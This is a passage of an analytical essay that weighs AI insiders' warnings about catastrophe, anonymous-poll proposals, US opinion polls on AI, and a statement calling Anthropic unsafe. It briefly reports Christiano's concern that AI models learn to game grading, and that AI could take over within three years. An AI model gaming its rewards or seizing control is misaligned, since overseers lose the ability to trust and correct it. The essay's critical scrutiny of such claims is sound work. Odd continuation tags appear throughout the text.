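Hubinger's most valuable statement was that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He is well placed to know this because finding such a plan is part of his job, and admitting that none exists embarrasses both him and his employer. His 10% estimate got far more attention, though he was less well placed to know that figure.

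Some former insiders also lack current knowledge. Kokotajlo told the Council that OpenAI took days to find out about the attack on Hugging Face. That timing fits Nolan's account, but Kokotajlo had left OpenAI well before the attack, so he presumably relied on the same kind of reports as everyone else for this claim.

Employees who own shares in their company have a financial interest, but it isn't obvious whether it encourages or discourages them from giving warnings. Warnings might make AI look powerful and raise the company's value, while a law that slowed development would probably lower it. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of surviving. He probably meant it, but there is no way to test whether he would.

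Coxon made a smaller sacrifice that others can verify. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he left after four. He also called for a general slowdown even though it could devalue the OpenAI equity he kept. He gained fame and became a leading voice for regulation, which some people may value more than money. But it seems unlikely that he planned this, since nobody could have counted on a resignation post reaching more than 100 million people.

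Private opinions are the hardest part of the testimony to judge. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear to him in private. If so, their public statements understate how worried they are. Reporters who had talked with dozens of insiders over several months also found them increasingly spooked, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). But people usually confide in someone they expect to agree with them, so a worried researcher will hear more worry from colleagues than an unworried one would.

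Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Perhaps they worry more because they know more. Another possible explanation at Anthropic is that people who had left OpenAI over safety founded the company, so its longest-serving employees were already worried when they joined.

The people who spoke up also knew one another's work, and some of them shared an office. Hubinger, Marks and Benton all do safety research at Anthropic. Christiano, who also supported the warning, wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei. Coxon was slightly outside this circle because he worked on pretraining, but he had chosen Anthropic partly for its views on safety. Because of these connections, ten endorsements from the group are stronger evidence than one, but far less than ten times as strong.

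The companies could easily clear up much of this by polling all research staff anonymously, with a fixed definition of catastrophe, a deadline and a published response rate. The poll would show whether Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" describes most of those staff or a worried minority, and it would test Marks's claim about seniority.

### Did the public change its mind?

Coxon's warning had precedents. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which made a similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests two reasons why Coxon reached so many more people. One is that Americans had already turned against data centres that year, largely over electricity bills. The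 other is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim can come to seem more plausible just because people keep hearing it.

A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's audience was about a hundred times the size of Sharma's, but his evidence was not proportionally greater.

It is less clear that all this attention changed anybody's opinion about AI. By coincidence, three polls with three different questions gave the same figure:

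- 64% of Americans told the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025 that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe, or that nobody ever should.
- 64% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos, before Coxon's post, that building data centres at a rapid rate is not a good thing.
- 64% of US adults said that AI is developing too fast in a poll from AP-NORC (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October.

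These figures would form a flat line on a chart, but the line would be meaningless. A person can want AI to develop quickly but not in their own town, or think it is moving too fast because of jobs.

Polls about extinction are also hard to compare. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data (2026), *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. In an earlier poll, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The three-point difference is weak evidence that concern rose, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about a risk without thinking it should be a global priority, and one poll covered only voters. Even with identical questions, two polls of 1,000 people can easily differ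 by three points by chance.

These polls show that most Americans were uneasy about AI both before and after September, but they can't show whether Coxon's post had an effect. In August, Amodei had said that warnings from AI leaders weren't the main cause of the public's distrust, and blamed the industry's failure to deliver on its big promises (Fortune (2026)). He has an obvious reason to say so, but the timing of the backlash against data centres partly supports him. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March, months before most people had heard of Coxon.

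### Christiano, Hinton and a statement against Anthropic

In November, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He had once put the chance of a takeover at about 20%, and in September he had spoken of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. His language had become stronger, but he gave no new number, so listeners couldn't tell whether his estimate had risen from 20% to 30% or to 70%.

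He did give a reason that others can examine. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026), he worries that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Researchers can measure how often models do this and whether it is getting worse, but not yet how likely a model that cheats on tests is to take the much bigger step of seizing power.

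Christiano had joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee two months earlier, which gives him a better view of what the company is building. A takeover warning also doesn't help the company's reputation. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He gave much the same warning when he left Google in 2023, so listeners learn less about his current opinion from it than they learn about Christiano's from his change of tone.

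On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, a criticism close to Coxon's. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. Anthropic had answered Coxon by pointing to a policy that sets out when to slow down or strengthen its safeguards, and the February decision undercuts that answer.

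More than a thousand people signed the statement within a week. The Next Web (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, whose advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one, both signed. People can sign because they expect extinction and think Anthropic is helping to cause it, or because they dismiss the risk but think a company that believes its own warnings ought to act on them. It would therefore be a mistake to add all the signers to a count of scientists who fear AI, since some may have signed out of frustration with the warnings.
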